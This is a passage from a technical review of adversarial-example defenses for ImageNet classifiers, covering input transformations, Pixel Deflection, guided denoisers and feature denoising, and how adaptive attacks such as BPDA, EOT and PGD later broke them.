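The symbol ⊙ means multiplication value by value, so the first term measures disagreement on the kept values only. The paper prints 1 − X where the formula above has X, which would fit z to the dropped values instead. With a fair coin this makes no practical difference, because X and 1 − X have the same distribution. The second term is the total variation, which adds up the differences between neighboring rows and between neighboring columns:

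TV(z) = Σₖ [ Σᵢ ‖z(i,:,k) − z(i−1,:,k)‖₂ + Σⱼ ‖z(:,j,k) − z(:,j−1,k)‖₂ ]

Here k runs over the three color channels, i over the rows and j over the columns.

Suppose someone takes a uniformly gray picture of 224 by 224 pixels and changes every value by 0.03, up or down at random. If z keeps this noise, the first term is zero and the second is about 25. If z is flat gray again, the second term is zero and the first is only about 8, so the minimization removes the noise. If the picture is instead half black and half white, the edge between the halves adds only 1.3 to the second term, while flattening the picture to gray would raise the first term to 137, so the edge stays. Fine texture such as fur is harder to tell from noise, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the method also changes the picture in its more detailed regions.

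Image quilting rebuilds the input entirely from patches of clean photographs. Its database holds 1,000,000 patches of 5 by 5 pixels, cut at random from ImageNet's training images. The defense replaces each patch of the input with one picked at random from the K most similar patches in the database. Where neighboring patches overlap, it joins them along the least visible seam. The attacker's pixels still determine which patches are most similar, so a perturbation can influence the output.

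### Results against an attacker who did not know the transformation

In all of these experiments, the attacker computed the perturbation as if there were no transformation. Guo and colleagues used four untargeted attacks: FGSM, a ten-step version of it, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack. Most of their tables use a perturbation whose L2 norm is 6% of the picture's. If the picture's pixel values have a root mean square of about 0.5, each value typically changes by 0.03, close to 8/255.

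The first experiments used an ordinary ResNet-50, a common image network, which classified 76% of the clean pictures correctly. Without a defense, it misclassified nearly all the attacked pictures. It classified 40–60% of them correctly when its predictions were averaged over 30 crops, and 30–40% after total variation minimization or quilting. Cropping had an advantage here because the network's training had included random crops but none of the other transformations.

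Guo and colleagues then trained new networks on transformed pictures and tested them on the adversarial examples computed on the original ResNet-50. The defenses did much better against this transfer attack. Quilting resisted 80–90% of the attacks even when the perturbation's L2 norm was close to 8% of the picture's. The best system combined cropping, total variation minimization and quilting with a different network, Inception-v4. It kept 70–72% accuracy under all four attacks, compared with 75% on clean pictures.

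The hardest test gave the attacker the newly trained networks themselves, though still not the transformation in front of them. For comparison, Guo and colleagues included a network with ensemble adversarial training, which learns from FGSM examples computed on several networks. The accuracies at 6% were:

| Attack | Cropping | Total variation | Quilting | Ensemble adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
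| None | 65.4% | 66.3% | 69.7% | 80.3% |
| FGSM | 49.5% | 31.4% | 39.6% | 69.2% |
| Ten-step FGSM | 43.9% | 41.0% | 33.2% | 5.1% |
| DeepFool | 44.9% | 44.7% | 34.5% | 1.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 41.1% | 48.4% | 30.5% | 22.2% |

With cropping, the classifier kept 41–50% accuracy under attack, compared with 65% on clean images. Rounding and JPEG compression were weak defenses in this setting. Guo and colleagues note that the comparison with adversarial training favors the transformations, because the attacker knew everything about the adversarially trained network but only half of each transformation defense.

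In the column for total variation minimization, a single-step attack did more damage than iterative ones, which is one of the warning signs from the previous section. FGSM left 31% accuracy, while the three iterative attacks left 41–48%. The iterative attacks had tuned their perturbations more closely to a network without a transformation, so the transformation disrupted them more. An attacker who included the transformation when computing perturbations would not have this problem.

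Guo and colleagues wrote that the most important property of a transformation in practice is whether an attacker can build it into the attack. They expected a median filter to be a weak defense because an attacker can compute gradients through it. They argued that a strong transformation should be random and non-differentiable, and that their two rebuilding methods met both conditions. Total variation minimization solves an optimization problem with random inputs, and quilting makes discrete choices, first of a patch and then of a seam. They also saw differentiability as a drawback of adversarial training, since it leaves the trained network open to ordinary gradient attacks.

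Their data give limited evidence that randomness contributes to the defense. In the first two experiments they ran quilting with K = 1, which always takes the single most similar patch, so the choice is not random. The 80–90% figure comes from that version. They used K = 10 in later experiments. They left attacks designed specifically against their transformations to future work.

### Random resizing and padding

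Xie and colleagues added two random steps before existing networks, leaving the networks unchanged. The first step resizes a 299 by 299 pixel image to r by r pixels, where r is a random whole number from 299 to 330. The second places the resized image at a random position inside a black 331 by 331 pixel square.

A picture of width r fits into the square in 331 − r + 1 horizontal positions and as many vertical ones. That makes 33² = 1,089 placements for r = 299 and 2² = 4 for r = 330. Adding up all the sizes gives

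2² + 3² + … + 33² = (33 · 34 · 67)/6 − 1 = 12,528

possible patterns. They are not equally likely. If every size has the same chance, each of the four patterns at r = 330 comes up once in 128 draws, and each of those at r = 299 once in 34,848. They are also much alike, since the picture grows by at most 10% and moves by at most 32 pixels.

The test set was 5,000 ImageNet pictures that all four of the networks under study classified correctly, so clean accuracy without the defense was 100% by construction. The random steps lowered it to between 97.3% and 99.3%. Xie and colleagues tried three levels of knowledge. The oblivious attacker worked on the bare network. The next attacker knew about the defense but computed the perturbation for one fixed pattern, with the picture at its original size in the center. The strongest attacker computed one perturbation against 21 fixed patterns at once,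 made up of four sizes in five positions each plus the full size of 331, which has only one position. This last attack took so much computation that they ran it on only 500 pictures. For the network Inception-v3, the accuracies with the defense in place were:

| Attack | Oblivious | One pattern | 21 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 2/255 | 65.1% | 63.8% | 41.2% |
| FGSM, ε = 10/255 | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
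| DeepFool | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |

The lowest figure, 32.8%, later became the reference point for the defense on this network. ResNet-v2-101, another of the four networks, fell to 21.7% under the same attack. Xie and colleagues took the table as evidence that the defense works even in what they called a very strong attack scenario.

The results can also be read less favorably. Under FGSM at 10/255, Inception-v3 kept 33.0% accuracy without any defense and 32.8% with the defense when the attacker allowed for 21 patterns. The random steps therefore gave no visible protection against this attack.

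DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack take many steps, but they minimize the perturbation, so the resulting image lies barely across the boundary between two classes, where almost any disturbance can push it back. In a side experiment, Xie and colleagues computed perturbations for images of 330 by 330 pixels and then enlarged the images to 331 by 331. Accuracy on Inception-v3 rose from 2.6% to 99.4% under DeepFool and to 97.8% under Carlini–Wagner. The resizing involved no randomness, and an attacker who knew about it could have computed the perturbation at the right size.

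Small changes of position and size seem to defend better than changes of color. Xie and colleagues also tested random brightness, saturation, hue and contrast against the oblivious attacker, and found all four much less effective than resizing and padding. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, for example, accuracy was 34.5% with random brightness and 96.9% with resizing and padding.

None of the three attackers used many steps, the full budget and fresh random patterns together. Xie and colleagues dismissed an attack on all 12,528 patterns as computationally impossible and said it might not converge.

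### Second place in the 2017 competition

The defense also did well against attacks that other people had written. Google Brain ran a contest at the 2017 NIPS conference in which some teams submitted attacks and others submitted defenses. The organizers ran every attack on 5,000 secret pictures and gave the results to every defense (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*). The attackers could neither see nor query the defenses. The budget varied at random between 4/255 and 16/255 from one batch of pictures to the next. A defense's score was its average accuracy over all the attacks.

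Xie and colleagues entered an adversarially trained network with a stronger version of their random steps. It averaged the predictions over 30 patterns, with sizes from 310 to 330, and mirrored the picture half the time. The narrower range of sizes leaves 3,794 patterns, or twice that with the mirroring. The entry scored 0.924 and came second of 107. The same kind of network without the random steps scored 0.773 and placed 56th. Averaging made the entry slower, with a median time of 126 seconds for 100 pictures, compared with 17 for the plain network, so the claim of almost no extra computation holds only for a single draw.

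Average accuracy over all attacks is a mild test because it includes the weak ones. Of the 156 attacks, 65 were targeted, and even the best of these produced its target label only 40% of the time. Kurakin and colleagues therefore also calculated each defense's accuracy against the attack that lowered it most. By that measure, the entry of Xie and colleagues scored 25.2% and the winner, a guided denoiser, scored 11.8%. The highest worst-case accuracy was 53.6%, from a team that had finished 24th. None of the attackers knew which defense they faced, so an attacker who did should have done at least as well.

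Kurakin and colleagues concluded that defenses of this kind can work in practice when the attacker does not know the model, but fail against an attacker who knows about the defense.

### The re-tests

Athalye and colleagues gave the attacker that knowledge. They used a different tool for each kind of transformation:

| Transformation | Tool |
|---|---|
| Random cropping and rescaling | EOT |
| Rounding to 3 bits | BPDA |
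| JPEG compression | BPDA |
| Total variation minimization | BPDA |
| Image quilting | BPDA |
| Random resizing and padding | EOT |

Each use of BPDA substituted the identity function for the transformation on the backward pass. The gradient computation therefore skipped the optimization problem in total variation minimization and the discrete choices in quilting, which Guo and colleagues had relied on.

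Athalye's team tested the defenses of Guo and colleagues on an Inception-v3 network, using the smallest perturbation in the original paper, 1% of the image's L2 norm. The strongest defenses had kept more than 60% accuracy against the old attacks at that size, but the new attack reduced the strongest one's accuracy to 0%. The new attack was also targeted, which is harder than the untargeted attacks used in the original tests.

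The paper gives the budget as a root-mean-square change of 0.05 in the text but 0.005 in the summary table. The table's value fits, since 1% of a typical pixel value of 0.5 is 0.005, slightly more than one brightness step in an 8-bit image.

Athalye and colleagues attacked the transformations one at a time, so their published 0% accuracy does not cover the combination of cropping, total variation minimization and quilting. But there is little reason to expect the combination to be much more robust, because an attacker can use BPDA and EOT together.

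Athalye and colleagues add that quilting may be stronger if the attacker does not know the exact quilting process, a caveat they credit to a conversation with the defense's designers. A secret patch database would then act somewhat like a password. Kerckhoffs's principle allows a secret key as long as the rest of the design can be public. But Guo and colleagues drew their patches from ImageNet, which is public, and an attacker could build a similar database from the same pictures. Athalye and colleagues did not report an experiment on how well a perturbation would carry over from one database to another.

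EOT broke random resizing, although Xie and colleagues had thought such an attack infeasible. It draws a fresh random sample of the 12,528 patterns at each step, so it does not need to use them all. EOT reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, even under the 10-out-of-10 rule, with ε = 0.031, a smaller budget than the 10/255 used for the 32.8% result.

In their view, the original 21-pattern attack had overfitted to its fixed patterns. The data from Xie and colleagues support this for the Carlini–Wagner attack. Inception-v3 was right only 0.6% of the time across the 21 patterns the attacker had used, but 62.9% of the time on fresh random patterns. Drawing new patterns at every step prevents this overfitting because the attack is no longer optimized against a small fixed set.

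A faulty reimplementation can make a working defense look broken, so it matters how carefully the testers worked. In their conference slides, Athalye and Carlini (2018) say they first reproduced the original claims against the weaker attacks and showed their results to the papers' authors. They also published their code.

### Pixel Deflection

A few months later, two more defenses for ImageNet appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR. One was the guided denoiser from the competition. Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018) presented the other in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*. Like Guo and colleagues, they reasoned that a defense should use a non-differentiable transformation, because attackers can easily compute gradients through a differentiable one.

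Pixel deflection adds a little noise to the picture and then smooths it. Each deflection replaces a random pixel with another chosen at random from a small square around it. The defense tries this 100 times per picture, with a window setting of 10 pixels. It is more likely to change pixels in the background, on the theory that attackers spread their changes over the whole picture while the classifier relies mainly on the object.

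To find the object, the defense computes an activation map, which records how strongly each part of the picture supports a given class. The top class of an attacked picture is probably wrong, so the defense combines the maps of the five most likely classes, with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The other likely classes usually stay the same after an attack, and in 38% of cases the wrong label was the second choice for the clean picture. After scaling, the map has a value v between 0 and 1 at each pixel. The defense deflects a chosen pixel with probability 1 − v, so it mostly leaves the object unchanged.

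The smoothing step uses wavelets, which describe a picture as a sum of small patterns at different positions, directions and scales. Each pattern has a coefficient c, and the defense shrinks every coefficient toward zero by a threshold T:

c′ = sign(c) · max(0, |c| − T)

Coefficients smaller than T become zero, and larger ones keep most of their size. T is approximately σ²/σₓ, where σ is a fixed setting for the assumed noise and σₓ measures how widely the coefficients vary in a given part of the wavelet decomposition. Parts with little genuine detail therefore get a higher threshold.

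Prakash and colleagues tested six attacks on ImageNet images that ResNet-50 had classified correctly. Without the defense, accuracy under attack ranged from 4.8% to 26.3%. With the defense and a majority vote over ten runs, it ranged from 81.5% under FGSM to 98.0% under Carlini–Wagner, and accuracy on clean images was 98.9%. They called these white-box attacks because the attacker knew the network's weights. In a note to their comparison table, however, they state that the attacker in those tests did not know about the defenses, and was therefore oblivious.

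Deflecting 100 pixels affects only a fraction of a percent of the picture, whereas an ℓ∞ attack such as FGSM can change every pixel. Surprisingly, deflection without smoothing still raised accuracy under an iterative version of FGSM from 14.1% to 82.4%, while wavelet smoothing without deflection reached only 31.2%. Cutting the deflections from 100 to 10 lowered accuracy only from 81.7% to 78.4% in a single run.

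The explanation is probably the same as for the one-pixel enlargement. Prakash and colleagues describe this attack as stopping as soon as it finds an adversarial example, so the perturbation has no margin and changing a handful of pixels can undo it. They also left PGD out of their tests because, they said, it did not scale well to large pictures.

Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke the defense by running PGD on the designers' own code, with BPDA for the pixel replacement. Accuracy fell to 0% at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, which they note is stricter than the budgets in the original paper. They also ran a targeted version, which succeeded 97% of the time when success required the chosen wrong label in at least 9 of 10 draws.

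Athalye and Carlini also objected to the choice of attacker. Carlini and Wagner had introduced the oblivious attacker as an extremely weak opponent, to show that some defenses failed even against it. Many published defenses already withstand such an attacker, and any serious attacker would consider that a defense might be in place. Such a defense may still be useful to a company that faces mostly careless attackers and can add a filter at no cost, but this is a much weaker claim than white-box security, and it holds only until someone adapts.

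### JPEG and rounding in later research

Later papers still use the two simplest transformations, JPEG compression and rounding, as convenient points of comparison. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) compares a defense modeled on the eye with rounding to 3 bits and JPEG at quality 75, the settings Guo and colleagues used. *Latent Danger Zone* (2025) tests a new attack that has no access to the target's internals against JPEG, rounding and Pixel Deflection. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 65.4% of the time against JPEG and 45.2% against rounding.

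Some perturbations survive compression even though they weren't designed to. *RAID* (2025) attacks detectors of AI-generated images and deliberately does not optimize its perturbations to withstand transformations. After JPEG compression at quality 75, the attacks succeeded 55.6–83.2% of the time against detectors built on convolutional networks. Against detectors built on CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, success fell from 86.5–97.6% without compression to 45.2–67.2% with it.

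Two studies from 2026 measured how much an attacker gains by taking JPEG into account. One of them, *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, alters images to influence agents that operate a computer. JPEG compression at quality 75 held the attack's success rate to 22.6%, but including compression in the optimization brought it back up to 41.3%. The paper also reports that every transformation strong enough to disrupt the attack changed the image by far more than the attacker's budget of 8/255.

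In *DRIFT* (2026), the attacker places a patch in the view of a robot's control model instead of making faint changes to the whole image. JPEG compression at quality 50 cut the attack's success rate to 2%. An adaptive version of the attack succeeded 28.7% of the time, still well below the rate without compression. The paper therefore recommends JPEG as a low-overhead mitigation, not as a general defense. Even that may be generous, because a better adaptive attack could succeed more often.

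## Denoisers trained on the classifier's own features

Crops, quilting and Pixel Deflection are transformations designed by hand, whereas a denoiser is a neural network that learns to undo an attack by training on attacked pictures paired with the clean originals. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) placed such a network in front of an ImageNet classifier and used the classifier's internal values to train the denoiser. Their high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD) won the 2017 competition.

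### Why cleaning the pixels was not enough

Liao and colleagues first trained a denoiser in the usual way. If x is the clean picture, x* the attacked one and x̂ the denoiser's output, the training minimizes

L = ‖x − x̂‖

where the bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences. They call the result a pixel-guided denoiser.

They tried two designs. An autoencoder squeezes the picture into a small representation and rebuilds it from there. It lost so much detail that the accuracy of the classifier, Inception-v3, fell from 76.7% to 58.3% on clean pictures. The other design, a U-net, kept clean accuracy at 75.3%. Its first half halves the width and height of the picture four times, and its second half restores them. Side connections carry features from the first half directly to the second, so fine detail does not have to pass through the narrow middle. The U-net also has an easier task.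 It predicts only the perturbation, dx̂, and the denoiser subtracts this from its input:

x̂ = x* − dx̂

The table gives the average pixel distance from the clean image and the classifier's accuracy for attacks computed without considering the denoiser. Budgets are in brightness steps out of 255.

| Denoiser | Distance, ε = 4 | Distance, ε = 16 | Accuracy, ε = 4 | Accuracy, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
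| None | 0.0177 | 0.0437 | 14.5% | 14.4% |
| Autoencoder | 0.0359 | 0.0360 | 51.4% | 36.7% |
| U-net | 0.0140 | 0.0164 | 20.0% | 13.8% |

At ε = 16 the U-net removed 62% of the noise, but accuracy fell slightly. At ε = 4 it removed only about a fifth. The autoencoder left far more noise at both budgets but gave much higher accuracy, so pixel distance is a poor predictor of whether the classifier will recover.

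To find out why, Liao and colleagues followed the remaining noise through the classifier. They measured the relative error at each layer l,

E_l = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖ / ‖f_l(x)‖

where f_l is the output of that layer, and averaged it over 30 attacked pictures. The error grew from layer to layer. At the top it was close to the error for pictures with no denoising at all, and much higher than for pictures with random noise. They call this the error amplification effect.

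The result is less surprising given the classifier's accuracy without a denoiser. Removing 62% of a perturbation of size 16 leaves one of about size 6, and an attack of size 4 was enough to reduce the undefended classifier's accuracy to 14.5%. The remaining perturbation can therefore still make the classifier get most images wrong if it points in a harmful direction.

### Training on the classifier's response

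HGD keeps the U-net and changes the loss:

L = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖

For each training pair, the clean picture and the denoised picture both go through the classifier, and the loss compares the two outputs at layer l. The gradient then runs back through the classifier, whose weights stay fixed, and adjusts the denoiser. Pixel errors that the classifier ignores cost nothing, while errors that it would amplify cost a lot. Liao and colleagues built three versions:

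- The feature-guided denoiser compares the outputs of the last convolutional layer.
- The logit-guided denoiser compares the logits.
- The class-label-guided denoiser uses the ordinary classification loss on the denoised picture. It is the only version that needs the true labels.

Liao and colleagues built the training set from 30,000 ImageNet pictures, 30 from each class. They attacked each picture in seven ways, which gave 210,000 adversarial images. Four of the attacks were FGSM, computed on each of three networks and on all three together. The other three were FGSM with two, four and eight steps, computed on the three networks together. Each attack used a random perturbation limit between 1 and 16.

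Training the denoiser took much less work than adversarial training. It required at most 30 passes over 210,000 images, or about 6 million image presentations. Ensemble adversarial training of the same classifier took about 200 passes over 1.2 million images, or 240 million presentations. However, the denoiser needs an already trained classifier.

### Results on prepared attacks

Liao and colleagues tested on 10,000 other images. The first set of attacks, which they called "white-box", used FGSM on Inception-v3 and four-step FGSM on the three training networks together. The attacker was oblivious because it ignored the denoiser. The second set consisted of transfer attacks, which applied the same two methods to Inception-v4, a network not used in training.

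| Defense | Clean | Oblivious, ε = 4 | Oblivious, ε = 16 | Transfer, ε = 4 | Transfer, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 61.2% | 41.0% |
| Pixel-guided U-net | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 67.5% | 55.7% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9% | 69.8% | 58.0% | 72.4% | 62.0% |
| Feature-guided | 76.1% | 73.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Logit-guided | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 72.2% |
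| Class-label-guided | 74.9% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 74.5% | 71.1% |

The logit-guided version, which became the default, reduced accuracy on clean images by only half a point. Accuracy was one point lower still under the oblivious attack at ε = 4, where the new loss raised it from 20.0% to 75.2% with the same U-net.

These results are good, but the test was easy because both oblivious attacks were also among the seven in the training set, and no test attack took more than four steps. The class-label-guided version did better on attacked pictures at ε = 4 than on clean ones, which is odd for a defense that only removes damage. Label leaking, which Liao and colleagues describe for FGSM, may explain this. The perturbation depends on the label used to compute it, so a network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation.

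The denoiser also worked with a classifier and on classes that were not used in its training. Liao and colleagues put the logit-guided denoiser trained with Inception-v3 in front of a ResNet, and the ResNet's accuracy under the oblivious-set attacks at ε = 16 rose from 38.4% to 71.7%. A denoiser trained with the ResNet itself reached 72.9%. When they trained a denoiser on 750 of the 1,000 classes and tested it on the other 250, accuracy was 73.9% at ε = 4 and 65.7% at ε = 16, compared with about 15% without the denoiser.

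The logit-guided denoiser's output contained more pixel noise than the attacked images. Liao and colleagues plotted each denoiser's predicted perturbation against the true one and fitted a line. A perfect denoiser would give a slope of 1. The pixel-guided denoiser's slope was below 1 because it removed only part of the perturbation. The logit-guided denoiser's slope was above 1, and the points were widely scattered. It subtracted too much and added changes of its own that pushed the classifier back toward the right answer. They therefore describe HGD as an "anti-adversarial transformer" as well as a denoiser. The defense thus relies on the same sensitivity to small changes that attackers exploit in the classifier.

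### First place in the 2017 competition

For the NIPS competition, the team trained four feature-guided denoisers, one for each of four classifiers, and averaged the classifiers' logits. Two of the classifiers had already gone through ensemble adversarial training, so the entry's results don't show the effect of the denoisers alone. The training data came from 14 kinds of attack, all at ε = 16.

A defense's score was its average accuracy over the attacks, and Kurakin and colleagues left out any attack that crashed or ran out of time. The published totals imply that 145 of the 156 attacks counted. The HGD entry scored 0.9532, first among 107 teams, and took about 50 seconds per 100 images, less than half the runner-up's time.

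The pictures were easier than those in ImageNet. The organizers labeled them with existing classifiers and then checked the labels by hand, which favors pictures that such classifiers get right. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that its network, the contest's baseline, had 97.9% accuracy on the clean test pictures. The winner's average score of 95.3% across attacks was therefore close to the ceiling, although its score against the worst attack was only 11.8%.

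### Attacks through the denoiser

Liao and colleagues call their attacks "white-box" in the abstract and main text, but concede in a footnote that the attacks "should be called oblivious attacks" under Carlini and Wagner's definition.

A real white-box attack needed no new method. The denoiser D is an ordinary differentiable network, so an attacker can treat D and the classifier f as a single network and follow the gradient of

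L( f(D(x)), y )

with respect to the input x. Training the denoiser already sends gradients back through the classifier and into the denoiser's weights. The attack only continues the same computation as far as the picture. There is no rounding that would call for BPDA and no randomness that would call for EOT.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) ran this test first, in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. Their replication of the defense had 75% accuracy at ε = 2 when the attacker ignored the denoiser, and 0% when PGD ran through both the denoiser and the classifier. Athalye and Carlini then used unmodified PGD to attack the designers' own code and trained models. Accuracy fell to 0% at 4/255, the smaller of the two perturbation budgets in the original tests, and the targeted attack produced the chosen wrong label every time.

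HGD's gradients were usable all along, so obfuscated gradients do not explain why it failed. The original evaluation simply had no attack that followed the gradients through the denoiser. Uesato and colleagues point to an earlier warning, a 2014 study in which Gu and Rigazio put an autoencoder in front of a digit classifier and found that it helped against an oblivious attacker but made the whole system more vulnerable to a white-box one. Liao and colleagues cite the same study as the first proposal to use denoising autoencoders as a defense.

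### Attacks that ignored the denoiser

Better transfer attacks also weakened the remaining claim. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) tested the competition winner against the five best attacks from the same competition. They counted a picture as correct only if the defense labeled all five attacked versions correctly. The winner's accuracy was 0.04%, or about 20 of the 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set. Without the two most effective attacks, it was 13.4%.

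The test was harsher than the competition because it used the all-or-nothing rule and a budget of 32/255, twice the competition's maximum and twice the budget used to train the denoisers. But an adversarially trained ResNet-152, which had also trained at 16/255, kept 43.1% accuracy in the same test, so the harsher conditions alone do not explain the denoisers' collapse.

Three of HGD's designers helped develop an attack that usually fooled it at the original budget. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, computed adversarial examples on four ordinary networks at ε = 16, using no knowledge of the denoiser, and tested them on HGD. Plain FGSM fooled it 4.9% of the time. An iterative attack with momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next, reached 38.6%. Randomly resizing and padding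 the picture during the attack raised this to 57.7%. Smoothing the gradient, which approximates averaging it over slightly shifted copies of the picture, raised it to 82.6%.

More recent attacks need only one source network. An attack in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) fooled HGD 92.3% of the time at ε = 16/255, using perturbations computed on a single Inception-v3. HGD's original accuracy of 72.2% under transfer attacks at the same ε therefore reflected the attacks of 2017 more than the defense's robustness.

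### The dispute over oblivious attackers

Liao and colleagues justify their choice of attacker by arguing that white-box attacks are less likely against deployed systems, which makes protection against attackers without access to the model more desirable. Uesato and colleagues reduced HGD's accuracy to 0%, but they still credit it with real progress against attackers who have no access to the model and do not know which defense is in use.

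The practical argument applies better to a transfer attacker than to an oblivious one, because someone with enough access to obtain the classifier's weights would probably notice the denoiser, or at least that the attack had stopped working.

The assumption came from Carlini and Wagner (2017), who studied ten methods for detecting adversarial examples in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. Besides the oblivious and white-box attackers, they defined a limited-knowledge attacker, who knows what kind of defense is in place and how its designers trained it, but does not have the trained model. They used the oblivious test as a first filter, because a defense that fails it will also fail against the other two attackers. A defense that passes still has to be tested against a stronger attacker.

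The limited-knowledge attacker is the most awkward case for HGD's defenders, because they assume a deployed system whose weights are secret, and this attacker doesn't need the weights. The attacker could train a substitute denoiser, run PGD through it and send the results to the real system. Training a denoiser takes 30,000 images and, in the original setup, six GPUs. A denoiser trained with one classifier also protected another almost as well as that classifier's own denoiser did, which suggests that different denoisers learn similar corrections. If so, an attack on one may well work on another. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) tested this idea on newer defenses that clean the image. It found that they withstand ordinary PGD but share weaknesses, so an attack built on one can exploit others. Athalye and Carlini also report that, in their experience, defenses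 that fail against white-box attacks tend to fail against attackers without the model's parameters.

It is still right to assume an attacker unaware of the defense for some questions, such as how much an unannounced denoiser would reduce the harm from adversarial pictures already in circulation. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) gives a rough answer for two modern classifiers, ViT and ConViT. The strongest attack in its tests of defenses, computed on a ResNet-50 at 16/255, fooled them 64.5% and 58.5% of the time, respectively, without a defense, and 38.8% and 38.2% of the time with HGD. The denoiser stopped more than a third of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

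## Denoising inside the network

Feature denoising filters the intermediate values that a classifier's layers compute, whereas the guided denoiser cleaned the image before the classifier processed it. Cihang Xie, who had also led the work on random resizing and padding, developed the method with a team from Johns Hopkins University and Facebook AI Research. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, they added filtering blocks to an image network and trained the resulting network on adversarial examples.

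### Noise in the feature maps

A convolutional network turns a picture into a stack of feature maps, or channels, each a grid of numbers showing how strongly one pattern appears at each position. Xie and colleagues compared feature maps from the middle of a ResNet-50 for clean and attacked pictures. In one example, PGD had changed the network's prediction from "digital clock" to "space heater". The clean picture's map had high values mainly where there was something to recognize, while the attacked picture's map also had them across irrelevant parts of the scene.

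This fits the error amplification that Liao and colleagues had measured. The budget limits the perturbation in the pixels but not its effect on the features. Xie and colleagues did not measure the noise. They found noise levels hard to compare between networks, because adding a block and retraining changes the size and distribution of all the features. Their evidence for the noise is therefore visual, and the case for the blocks depends on accuracy under attack.

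### The denoising block

Let xᵢ be the list of channel values at position i. The block filters the map to get yᵢ, then computes

zᵢ = xᵢ + W · yᵢ

The matrix W is a 1×1 convolution, which mixes channels in the same way at every position without mixing positions. A skip connection adds the input xᵢ back because the filter removes useful signal along with the noise. The block learns through W how much of the filtered version to add to the input.

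The most successful filter was non-local means, an older method from image processing. It replaces the features at each position with a weighted sum over all positions j in the map:

yᵢ = (1/C(x)) · Σⱼ f(xᵢ, xⱼ) · xⱼ

The function f gives more weight to positions with similar features, and C(x) scales the result. Xie and colleagues tried two versions:

- The Gaussian, or softmax, version sets f(xᵢ, xⱼ) = exp( θ(xᵢ)ᵀφ(xⱼ) / √d ) and C(x) = Σⱼ f(xᵢ, xⱼ). Here θ and φ are learned 1×1 convolutions and d is the number of channels. The weights are positive and add up to 1. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, compute the weights of their self-attention layers in the same way.
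- The dot-product version sets f(xᵢ, xⱼ) = xᵢᵀxⱼ and C(x) = N, the number of positions. Its weights need not add up to 1, and the filter itself has nothing to learn.

The dot-product version is simple enough to work out by hand. Since (xᵢᵀxⱼ)xⱼ equals xⱼxⱼᵀxᵢ, the whole filter is a multiplication by one matrix:

yᵢ = M · xᵢ, where M = (1/N) · Σⱼ xⱼxⱼᵀ

This matrix, M, strengthens combinations of channels that are common in the picture relative to rare ones. Suppose a map has 100 positions and two channels. An object covers 50 positions with the features (1, 0), the attack has produced a stray (0, 1) at one position, and everything else is zero. M then multiplies the first channel by 0.5 and the second by 0.01, so the object, which was as strong as the stray value before the filter, is 50 times stronger after it. If W multiplies the result by 10 and the block adds its input back, the output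 is 6 for the object and 1.1 for the stray value. The block keeps its input because the filter would shrink a real detail that filled only one position just as much.

The other three filters use only a small neighborhood of each position, such as a square of 3 by 3:

- The bilateral filter uses the same formula as non-local means, with j restricted to the neighborhood.
- The mean filter takes the plain average of the neighborhood.
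- The median filter takes the median of the neighborhood, separately for each channel.

A 3-by-3 mean filter turns a single 9 surrounded by zeros into a 3-by-3 patch of ones, while a median filter of the same size replaces the 9 with a zero.

All these filters have usable gradients and none is random, so an attacker can run ordinary PGD through the blocks without BPDA or EOT. Adversarial training needs those gradients both to adjust the weights and to compute the attacks, so the blocks must be differentiable, a property Guo and colleagues had considered a weakness in a defense.

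Xie and colleagues computed these attacks with 30 steps of PGD, with a perturbation limit of 16 out of 256 brightness levels. Each attack targeted a randomly chosen wrong class, and the training batches contained no clean pictures. The blocks trained against attacks on their own current weights, whereas the guided denoiser trained on a fixed collection of attacks on other networks. Training a ResNet-152 took about 52 hours on 128 GPUs even without the blocks.

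### How much the blocks add

The white-box tests used the same budget, 16/256, on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The attacker used PGD to push each image toward a random wrong class, and an image counted as correct if the network still gave the true label. The denoising network was a ResNet-152 with a Gaussian block at the end of each of its four main stages.

| Network, with adversarial training | Clean | 10 PGD steps | 2,000 PGD steps |
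|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 62.3% | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| ResNet-152 with denoising blocks | 65.3% | 55.7% | 42.6% |

Adversarial training accounts for most of this robustness. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) reported only 0.7% accuracy for an ordinarily trained Inception-v3 in white-box tests with a nearly identical budget. Adversarial training without the blocks reached 39.2% even under a 2,000-step attack, and the blocks added 3.4 points.

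Part of that gain comes from better classification in general, since the blocks also raised clean accuracy by three points. Under the 2,000-step attack, the plain network's robust accuracy was 63% of its clean accuracy. At the same ratio, the denoising network would have had a robust accuracy of about 41%. By this rough calculation, a little over half of the 3.4-point gain comes from classifying more clean images correctly, and the rest from losing fewer of them to the attack.

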